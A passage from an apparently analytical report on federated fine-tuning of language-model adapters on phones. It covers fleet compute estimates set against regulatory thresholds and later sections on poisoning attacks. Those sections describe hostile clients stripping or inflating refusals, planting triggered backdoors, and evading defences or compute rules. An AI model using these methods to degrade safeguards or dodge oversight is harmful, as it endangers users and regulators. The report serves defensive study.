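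On six of the seven question sets, plain averaging came within three points of training on one machine with all the data, and it clearly beat clients that trained alone. This is the best evidence so far that combined adapters can approach ordinary fine-tuning. The exception was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Federated training there did little better than training alone and finished about 21 points behind the single machine.

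FedProx did slightly better than plain averaging overall. Mixed ranks usually gave the worst results of the four federated methods, which Geng and colleagues attribute partly to padding with zeros.

Memory was the tightest constraint, and split training was the only method that ran on every device. Training an adapter for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, took about 10 gigabytes, and only the iQOO phone had enough. Geyko and colleagues trained a model three times as large in about a quarter of that memory, so the benchmark's memory failures seem to come as much from its software as from the phones.

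Geng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points even when half the devices dropped out, although training took longer. Slow devices delayed training more. With an even mix of the five device types, plain averaging reached the same accuracy as with Jetson boards alone but took about eight times as long.

The absolute timings are less trustworthy. Two of the benchmark's tests include the same undisturbed run of plain averaging, but it took about 1 hour in one test and 158 hours in the other. Split training was much slower than plain averaging in the first test and much faster in the second.

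### Training with part of the model on a server

In split training, the phone keeps only the first few blocks of the model and the server holds the rest. The phone runs its text through its blocks and uploads the activations from the last one. The server runs them through the remaining blocks, computes the loss and backpropagates to the split. It then returns the gradient, which the phone uses to update its own blocks. The server periodically averages the phones' parts of the model.

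The server needs the correct next word to compute the loss, so it would have access to what the user wrote. A U-shaped version avoids this by sending the server's final results back to the phone, which computes the loss and returns a gradient. Each training step then takes four transfers instead of two, and the phone has to stay connected throughout.

*Just Talk Once* (Geng, Chen and Luo, 2026) proposes an L-shaped version in which the server calculates the loss. The phone uploads the activations and the embedding of each correct next word, which is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The server adjusts its blocks so that their output moves closer to the correct embedding than to those of other words. Small models often use the same table of embeddings to read words and to predict them, so the server's loss is close to the usual one.

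They also tested a one-shot version. Each phone runs its data through its first blocks once, uploads all the activations and embeddings, and disconnects. The server can then train on the stored activations for any length of time.

The tests used five real devices, three Huawei nova 9 Pro phones and two Jetson boards, connected by Wi-Fi to a server with two data-center graphics chips. The table gives the cost of training Qwen2.5-0.5B on MMLU, a set of exam questions:

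| Version | Total traffic | Total time | Time each device was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 4.8 GB | 253 minutes | 241 minutes |
| L-shaped | 4.4 GB | 167 minutes | 134 minutes |
| One-shot | 1.0 GB | 46 minutes | 5 minutes |

Because the server did most of the computation, the same devices could help train much larger models. An adapter raised the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, from 58.1% to 72.5% with the L-shaped version and 72.7% with the U-shaped one.

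The privacy protection is weak, though. Geng, Chen and Luo matched embeddings to words in the model's table and got the right word 94% to 99.7% of the time. They use this to show that embeddings are good training targets, but a server with the table could also use it to read the user's words. They assume that the server doesn't have the table, yet an operator that supplied the model would have it. They suggest that phones could scramble the embeddings with a secret key, but they leave open how to stop the activations from revealing the text.

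Split training also leaves most of the phones' computing power unused. In the Llama 3.1 8B test, each device ran two of the model's 32 blocks. In the one-shot version, the phones only run inference and the server does all the training. Split training therefore involves little of the training outside data centers that might worry a regulator.

### What companies have reported

As of October 2026, there is no known public account of a company training language-model adapters on its users' phones and combining them. Xu and colleagues describe Gboard models trained on phones, but those phones retrain a whole small model instead of an adapter.

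Google's researchers don't treat adapter training on phones as practical. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that computing gradients on the device is "infeasible for LLMs", and point to the newer form of federated learning that trains in enclaves on a server. They note that high-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything they run, and that the weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 gigabytes even in four bits. Laboratory studies have trained adapters for models of about this size on single phones, so "infeasible" is too strong a description of what a phone can do, and is better evidence of what Google considers workable in a product for ordinary users.

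Augenstein and colleagues instead propose a hypernetwork, a model that produces the weights of another model. It converts examples of a user's writing into a list of numbers that describes the user, then uses that list to produce the A and B matrices of a personal adapter. The phone only has to run the hypernetwork forwards. The company trains the hypernetwork once on data from many people, and they say that it could do so in enclaves. Their experiments used public datasets, so the paper doesn't show that Google has put the method into a product.

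Other developers create training text to avoid using user data. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes this approach for typing-correction models with billions of parameters, and notes that deployed mobile apps already have systems for producing such text.

*Sakak* (2026), a short brief by the industry analysis firm Intellyx, comes closest to claiming production use. It says that the start-up Sakak's CANDiY product uses federated learning to personalize language models that run on users' devices. However, it describes each device as training its own model, which could mean on-device personalization with nothing pooled, and it reports no user numbers or test results.

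## How much training a fleet of phones could do

A phone can train an adapter for a model with 3 billion parameters, and a server can combine adapters from several devices. There is no public record of anyone doing both with a large fleet, so any estimate of what such a fleet could achieve must be calculated from measurements of single phones.

### One night on a million phones

The best-measured case is SmolLM3-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro, which Geyko and colleagues timed over complete training runs. Each token goes through the 3 billion weights three times, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per pass:

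3 billion weights × 2 operations × 3 passes = 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token

A hot iPhone settles at about 87 tokens per second. Over eight hours, that makes 2.5 million tokens, or 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP. A million such phones would do 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a night. The table shows how long a fleet would need to reach three totals that AI rules use as markers:

| Total computation | A million phones | 100 million phones |
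|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 nights | 11 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 220 nights | 2 nights |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,200 nights (6 years) | 22 nights |

On these numbers, a company with 100 million recent phones in use could do 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. The largest training runs probably passed that total in 2025. But the table assumes top-end phones that train all night, every night. It also assumes that each operation is equally useful however many phones take part, and that the phones never run out of text.

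### The same work on rented chips

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has a rated peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs get well below that. At 40% of peak, one H100 does 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a million phones working for a night do as much as about 1,300 H100s working for a day. While both are running, one H100 does the work of about 250 phones.

The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis lists the H100 at $2.82 per hour in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At that price, renting enough H100s to do the million phones' night of work would cost about $89,000, or 9 cents per phone. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would put the cost between $87,000 and $112,000. Reaching 10^25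 FLOP would cost about $20 million at SemiAnalysis's price.

The iPhone uses about as much energy per operation as a data-center chip. At 0.04 joules per token, it uses 2.2 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts at 40% of peak speed uses 1.8 trillionths, and the rest of the server and the cooling might double that. The comparison slightly favours the iPhone, because its figure is for 4-bit weights and the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. Android phones did worse, and in the test by Zheng and colleagues a OnePlus 15 used about 11 trillionths, five times as much as the iPhone.

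Training draws about 4 watts, so eight hours uses roughly 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs the phone's owner less than a cent in most places. A million phones training at once would draw about 4 megawatts.

### How many phones would take part

Most phones have too little memory to train a model with several billion parameters. Geng and colleagues consider models of that size infeasible on typical edge devices and tested none larger than 1 billion parameters. Phones must also be idle, charging and on Wi-Fi to train, and some of their work is wasted.

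Here is a rough discount. The first two rows are guesses:

| Condition | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| The phone has enough memory | 20% |
| It is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi all night | 30% |
| The server accepts its update | 75% |
| Its speed, compared with an iPhone 17 Pro | 68% |
| All four together | 3% |

The 75% comes from Google's logs for one group of phones in 2019. The 68% is for a fleet in which half the phones match the iPhone and half match the OnePlus 15. Without an external cooler, the OnePlus 15 averaged 27 tokens per second on a 4-billion-parameter model, which is 37% of the iPhone's speed in operations per second.

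With these numbers, an operator would need about 33 million handsets to get a million full nights of training. If the first two shares were twice as high, 8 million would be enough. Several phone makers have fleets that large, so the supply of phones doesn't rule out the estimate, though it does limit who could run such a fleet. An ordinary iPhone app can't train on the graphics processor overnight with the screen off, so a fleet of iPhones would probably need Apple's cooperation.

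### Why more phones help less and less

An operator with a million phones would have to combine their work, and the returns from combining more phones fall quickly. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) simulated cohorts of up to several hundred clients on four datasets. Two were for image recognition, one was for predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and one was for predicting the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum.

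Increasing the number of clients per round from 1 to 10 sped up training a lot, but the benefit of adding more nearly disappeared somewhere between 10 and 50. This point didn't seem to depend on the size of the population. Fifty clients were 10% of the training clients in one image dataset, but only about 0.015% of the 342,477 in the Stack Overflow data.

The reason is that clients' updates point in different directions, which makes their average shorter. Charles and colleagues found that the updates were almost orthogonal, or at right angles to each other, on average. When M updates of length 1 are all orthogonal, their average has a length of 1/√M, so the server's step is a tenth as long as one client's update with 100 clients and a hundredth as long with 10,000.

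The server can simply take longer steps, but this works only up to a point. Suppose the updates have a small part in common, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is 0.01 on average (0 would mean orthogonal and 1 identical). The squared length of the average is then

1/M + (1 − 1/M) × 0.01

The common part accounts for 0.01 of this however many clients there are, and the rest is noise from differences between clients. The common part makes up half of the total with 100 clients, 91% with 1,000, and 99% with 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 clients therefore takes ten times as much computation but only reduces noise from 9% of the total to 1%. The 0.01 is invented, but any small value gives the same pattern with a different turning point.

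Charles and colleagues tried several remedies. Increasing the server's step in proportion to cohort size made training collapse on one of the image tasks when cohorts exceeded 100. Increasing it with the square root of cohort size was safer but had mixed results, and it lowered accuracy for the largest cohorts on two of the four datasets. Dividing each averaged update by its own length worked better on most tasks and added no new settings. Starting with 50 clients and doubling the cohort every 300 rounds, up to 800, used data nearly as efficiently as a fixed cohort of 50 and came close to the accuracy of a large one.

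Training accuracy also collapsed more often with large cohorts. On handwriting recognition, 80% of the runs with 800 clients lost at least half their training accuracy in a single round, compared with none of the runs with 10. A larger cohort is more likely to include a client whose data fits the current model badly, and that client's update can be very large. Limiting the length of each update prevented the collapses.

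Larger cohorts still helped somewhat. They needed fewer rounds, and within the test's 1,500 rounds they reached accuracies that small cohorts didn't. But they needed many more examples to reach the same accuracy, so they made less progress per FLOP.

These were small models from before the current generation of language models, and larger models may benefit from larger cohorts. Later tests on language models don't settle whether they do, because the tests use few clients. In *Task-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning for MoE-based Large Language Models* (2026), plain averaging scored about 0.55 on a mix of reasoning and knowledge tests with 10 clients and 0.51 with 30. The paper's own method fell from 0.59 to 0.53. Tests like this usually divide one dataset among the clients, so the drop may come partly from each client having less data.

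*Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026) used 5 to 20 clients to train adapters for Llama 2 7B. Training stagnated with LoRA's usual scaling constant, which shrinks as the rank grows. The paper instead uses a constant proportional to √(N/r), where N is the number of clients and r is the rank. The √N offsets the same shrinkage that Charles and colleagues saw, and with this constant, performance stayed steady as the number of clients grew. More clients therefore need not hurt performance, at least up to 20 with similar data, but this result is not evidence that a million would help.

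The most encouraging result for a large fleet comes from data centers. DiLoCo trains several copies of a model separately for many steps before a server merges them, much as in federated averaging. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted formulas that predict how well it works for different model sizes and numbers of copies. In many settings, DiLoCo gave a better model than ordinary training on the same number of tokens, while cutting communication by a factor of more than 100. So infrequent merging is not in itself a problem. But each copy ran on data-center hardware and could process large batches. A phone handles one example at a time and would take about 5,000 steps in a night on its owner's text alone, so the models on different phones could drift far apart.

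The number of phones that can usefully train at once therefore matters more than the size of the fleet. The next table repeats the estimate for different numbers. It makes the harsh assumption that any phones beyond the stated number add nothing:

| Phones training at once | Equivalent H100s while running | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (the most in Meta's test) | 10 | 850 nights | 230 years |
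| 6,500 (Google's large keyboard cohorts) | 26 | 340 nights | 93 years |
| 100,000 | 400 | 22 nights | 6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 2 nights | 220 nights |

An operator could roughly double the speed in the first two rows by rotating phones every few minutes, because a cool iPhone trains at 166 tokens per second. A fleet spread across time zones could also train around the clock. Even with both, a cohort of 6,500 phones, the size Google used, would take about 15 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Google chose that size mainly to protect privacy, so the real limit for a large language model might be higher, but nobody has published a test with 100,000 phones.

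### The text runs out before the computation

The 405-record history in the iPhone study came to only about 0.2 million tokens per pass. The person wrote even less than that, because each training example repeats up to four earlier records. An iPhone takes about 40 minutes per pass, so in eight hours it could train on the same history 12 times, and the model would increasingly memorise the text instead of learning from it.

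Many people have less text than that. In Google's early keyboard training, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences, an average of 400 each. At about 13 tokens per sentence, that is roughly 5,000 tokens per phone, which an iPhone could train on in one minute.

Suppose everyone in a fleet had as much text as the person with 405 records. Three passes over it take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, so the operator would need:

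- about 9 million people to use 10^23 FLOP
- about 870 million people to use 10^25 FLOP
- about 8.7 billion people to use 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the world's population

Product reviews are only a small part of what a phone stores. A full archive of someone's emails and messages might be many times larger, photos and recordings add more, and people produce new data every day. But an operator would need permission to train on all of it, and much of it is repetitive.

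The operator could instead send the phones text to train on. This would be easy, since 2.5 million tokens take up only about 10 megabytes, the size of a few photos. But the phones would then be slow, unreliable chips with no privacy advantage over training on the same text in a data center. Using them would make sense only if the operator had a strong reason to avoid data centers.

### A small adapter

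How much these limits matter depends on what the operator wants to change in the model. The smallest job is training a shared adapter that teaches the model one task, such as writing replies.

A rank-8 adapter for the query and value matrices in all 36 blocks of SmolLM3-3B has about 1.9 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is 4 megabytes, which a phone can download and upload in seconds. *FedAttr* (2026), a study of how to trace clients' contributions, uses a much larger adapter, with rank 64 on four matrices in each block of Llama-3.2-3B. It reports 24.1 million numbers, or 0.75% of the model, but the usual formula for adapter size gives about 37 million. At two bytes per number, the update would take 48 megabytes by the paper's count and 73 by the formula.

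The table compares these adapters with updates to whole models. Each phone downloads about as much as it uploads:

| What the phones train | Upload per phone per round | Upload from 6,500 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter, 3-billion-parameter model | 4 MB | 25 GB |
| Rank-64 adapter, 3-billion-parameter model | 48–73 MB | 310–480 GB |
| Every weight of a 500-million-parameter model | 1 GB | 6.5 TB |
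| Every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model | 6 GB | 39 TB |

Training an adapter also takes modest computation. Suppose an operator runs 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, as Google did for its Japanese keyboard model, and each phone trains on 5,000 tokens per round. The phones would process about 100 billion tokens in total, using 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of 10^23. Renting H100s to do the same training would cost about $3,500.

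Computation hardly matters for this task. The operator is limited by how much relevant text people have and how many rounds it takes to learn from it. The result could still reach many people, because the operator can send the finished adapter to every phone that has the base model, including phones that took no part in training.

### Every weight of a phone-sized model

Retraining all of a model's weights could change it far more than an adapter can, but it takes about 8 bytes of memory per weight. An iPhone app is limited to about 6 gigabytes, which is enough for around 750 million weights. Activations also need some of that memory, so half a billion weights is a reasonable guess for the largest model that fits.

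Training a model of that size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP on phones, including recomputed activations. A million phones could do that much arithmetic in a night, and 6,500 phones would need about 140 nights.

Communication is the tighter limit. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, sending a 1-gigabyte update takes about 7 minutes, longer than a round of Gboard's early training. Phones would have to train for an hour or more between uploads to make the transfer worthwhile, which gives their copies of the model more time to drift apart. If all million phones took part, the server would receive a million gigabytes per round.

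Hiding the updates from the server would also be harder. Daly and colleagues report that Google has scaled secure aggregation to models with millions of parameters and thousands of phones per round, but an update to half a billion weights would be far larger.

Phones also have too little personal text for this job. Ten trillion tokens is 10 million for each of a million people, about 50 times the amount in the 405-record history. The operator would have to supply most of the text, and could do the same training on rented H100s for about $60,000. The result would be a small model much worse than those that many developers already give away.

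An operator could get around the memory limit by training an adapter, merging it into the base model and then training a new adapter. Repeating this many times could change a 3-billion-parameter model substantially. But the phones would have to download the new base model after each merge, which is about 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight.

### A frontier model

The models that most concern regulators don't fit on a phone. Developers rarely publish the sizes of these models, but one with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. An iPhone app can use about 6 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than 80 phones to hold the model.

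Those phones could in theory form a chain, with each one running a few of the model's layers and passing its results to the next. Every training example would have to travel along the whole chain and back over home internet connections. If one phone dropped out, the chain would break. With 8% of phones dropping out, a typical rate in Google's system, a chain of 83 phones would finish a round about once in 1,000 attempts. Backup phones would help, but each would need its own copy of part of the model.

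An adapter trained on a small model can't be used on a large one, because its matrices have the wrong dimensions and the large model represents information differently.

Memory therefore prevents a fleet from fine-tuning a frontier model, even though the amount of computation looks feasible. Such a job takes roughly 10^24 FLOP, which a million phones could perform in 22 nights. The same computation would cost about $2 million on rented H100s, which is little for a company that has just used 10^26 FLOP to train the model.

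Phones could still influence a frontier model by supplying data. The operator could collect examples in enclaves, or use a small model trained on phones to choose training text for a large one, as Google has begun to explore. In either case, the large model trains in a data center, where compute rules already apply.

### What a fleet has that rented chips lack

A fleet is useful mainly because it gives access to text that people would not otherwise share, such as the private messages of millions of users. Its computation matters less, because an operator can rent enough to train a useful adapter for a few thousand dollars.

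A fleet would also let an operator avoid the records that buying or renting chips could leave for a regulator to follow. This advantage is weak at the scales companies have used. The 6,500 phones in a Google cohort match about 26 H100s, which fit into four ordinary servers. Four servers would be much easier to hide than software on thousands of strangers' phones.

The advantage would exist only if hundreds of thousands of phones could train one model together without wasting most of their work. A million phones training at once would match about 4,000 H100s, a cluster that is hard to conceal. It is not known whether a cohort of that size could work, and the evidence from smaller cohorts suggests that most of the extra phones would add little.

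## Faulty and hostile updates

The estimates of a fleet's capacity assume that every phone returns honest, useful work. Real fleets include phones with unrepresentative data or faulty software. An attacker might also control some of the phones or invent fake ones, and the operator might be dishonest. Any of these can change the pooled model in ways the other participants didn't intend, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

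### Bad updates from honest phones

Averaging cancels errors that differ from phone to phone but not errors that many phones share, which software bugs often cause. Zheng and colleagues found that one 4-bit weight format made a model's gradients almost useless. If a tenth of the phones in a cohort had the same chip and the same bug, their updates could all be wrong in the same direction.

Unrepresentative data has a similar effect. When Meta's server discarded updates from slow phones, the model got worse for the people who typed most, even though every phone had worked correctly.

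Honest training can also undo some of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a handful of harmless examples, used in a particular way, substantially weakened refusals in small chat models. A filter for harmful text would be unlikely to catch such examples. That test wasn't federated, but *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a federated test with 10 simulated clients. The pooled model got a safety score of 95 when the clients also trained on safety examples and 38.5 when they didn't.

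People's messages contain few polite refusals of dangerous requests, so training an adapter on them could presumably make the model refuse fewer such requests than the base model does, even without an attacker.

### What clipping guarantees

The clipping that Google uses for differential privacy is also the basic protection against bad updates. If the server clips every update to length C and averages n of them with equal weight, k devices that work together can move the average by at most

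k × C / n

The devices reach this limit when all k updates have length C and point the same way. For Gboard's British English model, C was 5. With a cohort of 6,500 phones, the limits are:

| Coordinated phones | Share of the cohort | Most they can move the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0008 |
| 65 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 650 | 10% | 0.5 |

Honest phones don't move the average far either, because their updates point in many different directions. If the average cosine between honest updates is 0.01, as in the earlier illustration, and each update has length 5, their average has a length of about 0.5. Hostile phones that make up 1% of the cohort could then move the average a tenth as far as all the honest phones combined, and 10% could move it as far as the honest phones do.

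The limit also applies to each round separately, so if 65 hostile phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds and always pushed the model in the same direction, their pushes could add up to 100. Updates from honest phones would counteract any change that made the model worse at predicting their users' text, but not a change that had no effect on those predictions.

Equal weighting also matters because, if the server weighted updates by their number of examples, a hostile phone could gain influence by falsely reporting a million sentences. The operator has to ignore or cap reported counts for the formula to hold.

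### How many hostile phones to expect

Researchers often tested their defences with 20% to 50% of devices under an attacker's control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that 25% of Gboard's roughly 1 billion installations would be 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% of devices a realistic maximum for attackers who only put bad data on phones, and 0.01% for attackers who break into the phones' software and send any update they like. They based these estimates on earlier surveys and discussions with experts. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in the answer.

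They tested attacks that try to make a model less accurate overall, using small classifiers and 25 to 50 simulated devices per round. The table shows accuracy when the server averaged the updates without clipping:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of devices train on bad data | 0.01% send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
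| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for handwriting, and elsewhere reports losses of about 5 points for bad data and 2 for arbitrary updates. With clipping, the loss at these shares was at most 1 point on every task. When attackers controlled 0.1% of devices and sent arbitrary updates for 5,000 rounds, clipping kept the loss below 5 points. More complicated defences did no better at realistic shares, and some would be too slow for cohorts of thousands.

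Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of unclipped averaging to chance, because most rounds include no hostile device. This robustness wouldn't carry over to cohorts as large as Gboard's later ones. If 0.01% of devices are hostile, a cohort of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including at least one, while a cohort of 6,500 has a 48% chance. A single arbitrary update can ruin an unclipped average, so an operator with large cohorts needs clipping.

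### Fake devices

An attacker who can create fake devices doesn't need to break into real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this case and assume that the operator can detect fakes. They argue that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before using federated learning.

Android's attestation service blocks programs that imitate phones, but a genuine phone can still hold text that an attacker wrote. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25. To supply 1% of each cohort on average, an attacker would need about 1% of the phones that Google could choose from, so smaller language groups are cheaper to attack. The attacker would need around 8,300 phones in Portugal, costing about $210,000, and 166,000 in Gboard's largest language group, costing about $4.2 million. The attacker would also have to keep the phones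 running and avoid detection.

### Attacks on refusals

Accuracy tests are a poor way to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because an attacker may want to remove the refusals without affecting the model's other behavior. Several studies have simulated this attack by giving a minority of clients training examples in which the model complies with harmful requests.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B with 10 clients, 3 of them hostile. Each client had 500 examples, and 3 clients took part in each of 100 rounds. Another AI model judged whether the pooled model's answers to harmful requests were safe. The share of safe answers was 66% without hostile clients and 26% with them. The helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10, so an operator who measured only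 helpfulness would have missed the attack.

Llama 2 7B was a base model with no safety training, so the hostile clients mainly stopped it from learning to refuse. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started with four chat models that already refused reliably, answering fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Two of the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size that a recent phone can train. After 20 rounds with 1 or 5 hostile clients out of 15, most of the four models answered more than 70% of harmful requests.

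The damage also persisted after the attack ended. In a shorter test, three hostile clients took part for about five rounds, after which the models answered up to 65% of harmful requests. The hostile clients then left, and nine honest clients trained the models on medical questions for about six more rounds. The rate hardly changed, because the medical questions did not train the models to refuse again.

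An attack can also make a model refuse more questions. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, a hostile minority of participants made the pooled model refuse questions about a topic they chose. A test that counts only how often a model refuses harmful requests wouldn't detect this.

These results are hard to apply to a large fleet. The smallest hostile share that Li, Ye and their colleagues tested was 1 client in 15, or almost 7%, which is about 67 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Ye and colleagues also tried 100 clients, but kept 30% of them hostile. The effect of a 0.1% share on refusals is unknown. It could be small because clipping limits how much each client can change the model, or it could build up over thousands of rounds because honest users' text doesn't reverse it.

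### Which defences restored refusals

Most older defences compare the updates in a round and discard or shrink those that stand out. Li and colleagues tried four such rules on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, using 12 honest clients and 3 hostile ones. The honest clients either all had medical questions, all had maths problems, or were split evenly between the two. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after training with plain averaging and with three of the rules. Before training, it answered 1.3%.

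| How the server combined updates | Medical only | Maths only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median of each number | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| DnC (removes outliers) | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| Clipping and grouping similar updates | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Clipping and grouping kept harmful answers rare in both single-subject tests, while DnC did so only in the medical one. Every rule failed when the data was mixed, because honest updates already pointed in different directions and the hostile ones no longer stood out. A fleet of phones is closer to the mixed case. In the medical-only test with plain averaging, accuracy on medical questions rose from 56.9% to 64.5% despite the attack, so that measure alone would not have revealed it.

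Ye and colleagues had no more luck with six rules of this kind. They suggest that honest and hostile examples both teach the model to answer fully and directly, which makes the updates look alike. They then left the updates alone and repaired the pooled model. After the last round, the server trained the adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe refusals and ordinary helpful answers. The table shows the results for one of their test settings:

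| Method | Answers judged safe | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile clients | 66% | 4.19 |
| Hostile clients, plain averaging | 26% | 4.14 |
| Hostile clients, best of the six rules | 28% | 4.16 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44% | 4.11 |
| Repair with examples written by another AI model | 84% | 4.23 |
| Repair with examples written by the model itself | 73% | 3.73 |

The repair also worked with 50 and 100 clients, though it can reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Li and colleagues added a few rounds of safety training, harmful answers fell below 10%, but the maths accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 20% during those rounds. An operator that keeps training on users' phones would have to repeat the repair before each release.

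*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues that a damaged model is hard to repair because the operator may not know which examples caused the damage or how they changed the model. It proposes strengthening refusals before the later training starts so that they are harder to remove. The method wasn't designed for phones, but it would suit a fleet of them because it needs no access to users' data.

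Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, went back to inspecting updates, but used a small classifier, trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and hostile updates, instead of comparing updates with each other. During federated training, the server gave suspicious updates less weight. On Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of clients hostile, the share of safe answers was 15% with plain averaging, at most 21% with any of seven older rules, and 77% with the best version of the classifier. It was 76% without any hostile clients. The classifier worked about as well when half the clients were hostile.

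The classifier was trained on the same kinds of harmful data that the hostile clients later used, so it might miss an unfamiliar attack. It also needs retraining for each base model. The best version requires every client to train a second adapter, which the server uses only for checking. This doubled the memory needed in the test. An attacker who controls the phone's software could presumably train the second adapter on harmless data and pass the check.

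### Checking updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't run the classifier, compare updates or clip them. Each phone has to clip its own update, and a phone with altered software can skip that step.

One proposal is for the phone to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to let the server verify that a hidden update is no longer than C without revealing anything else about it. This would restore the kC/n limit. It wouldn't detect a hostile update of normal length, and the proof would have to cover every number in the update, which takes extra computation and data.

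Enclaves allow closer inspection because a program inside one could clip each update, run a classifier on it and release only the combined result. In Google's newer design, the enclave also computes the gradients, so a hostile phone can supply misleading text but can't send an arbitrary update. Arbitrary updates did more damage per device than misleading text in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The enclave program could also screen the text, but harmless text can weaken refusals too, and attackers could study the published program to find out what it looks for.

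Some poisoned text comes from honest users who unknowingly hold it, for example in messages they received. *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with poisoned examples that are scattered across many clients and meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Its defence targets the examples themselves and uses information from all the clients, because one client may have too little data to reveal the pattern.

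The operator can also test the combined model before releasing it. Neither this test nor the repair by Ye and colleagues needs individual updates, so both work with any form of secure aggregation. The operator can't tell from a bad result which phones were responsible, but can go back to the last good version.

### A dishonest operator

None of these defences helps if the operator is the attacker, because the operator runs them. The operator could skip the clipping or add its own update after combining the others. Phones cannot tell whether the model they receive is what their updates produced. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker able to control more than 10% of a fleet would probably be an insider at the app's maker, who could also control the server. Someone who hijacked the update system would have the same power.

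Daly and colleagues set a goal for future systems in which phones and servers would check each other's software by attestation, so a phone could confirm which program combined the updates. But an approved program can still produce a harmful model if the operator gives it harmful data, so outsiders would also need to test the model.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A round can take only a few minutes, so an outside evaluator can't test the model after each one. Adapters are small enough, though, for the evaluator to keep every released version and run the same tests on each. To check that the operator submits the version it distributes, the evaluator could compare the submitted adapter's digital fingerprint with that of the adapter on an ordinary phone.

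The tests need to be large enough to detect small changes. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests, and an update raises that to 4%. In a test with 500 requests, the old version would usually answer between 4 and 16, and the new version between 11 and 29. These ranges overlap, so one test could miss the increase. With about 1,100 requests, the evaluator would detect it roughly four times out of five.

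Gradual change is easier to miss. If each release raised the rate by half a point, no comparison between consecutive releases would look alarming, but with a release every three days, the rate would rise by 10 points in two months. The evaluator should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the original base model, as well as with the previous release.

The choice of automatic judge also affects the result. Ye and colleagues used one judge that looked for typical refusal phrases and another that was an AI model. With the phrase-matching judge, the repair with an existing dataset scored 69% for safety and the repair with the model's own examples scored 63%. With the AI judge, the scores were 44% and 73%. An evaluator should use more than one judge and keep the same judges across releases, so that a change in score reflects a change in the model. The tests should also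 include harmless questions on a wide range of topics to detect unwanted refusals.

A backdoor could still pass all of these tests, because the evaluator is unlikely to guess the trigger. The evaluator can also test the training process. It could run the operator's software with simulated phones, make some of them hostile, and measure how large the hostile share must be before refusals weaken. The result would remain useful across many releases, as long as the operator kept the same base model, clipping limit and cohort size.

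If each phone also trains a personal adapter on top of the shared one, there may be millions of slightly different models. The evaluator can test the shared adapter and a sample of personal adapters from volunteers, but a good result for the shared adapter doesn't guarantee that every phone's model still refuses harmful requests.

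## What the compute rules measure

An outside evaluator can test a fleet's model only if the operator agrees or a law requires it. Most AI laws that could require such testing apply only above a certain amount of computation. Some rules count all the computation used for a model, wherever it happened, while others measure the computing power of a single site. A fleet of phones could in principle reach a limit on a model's total computation, but almost never a limit on a single site.

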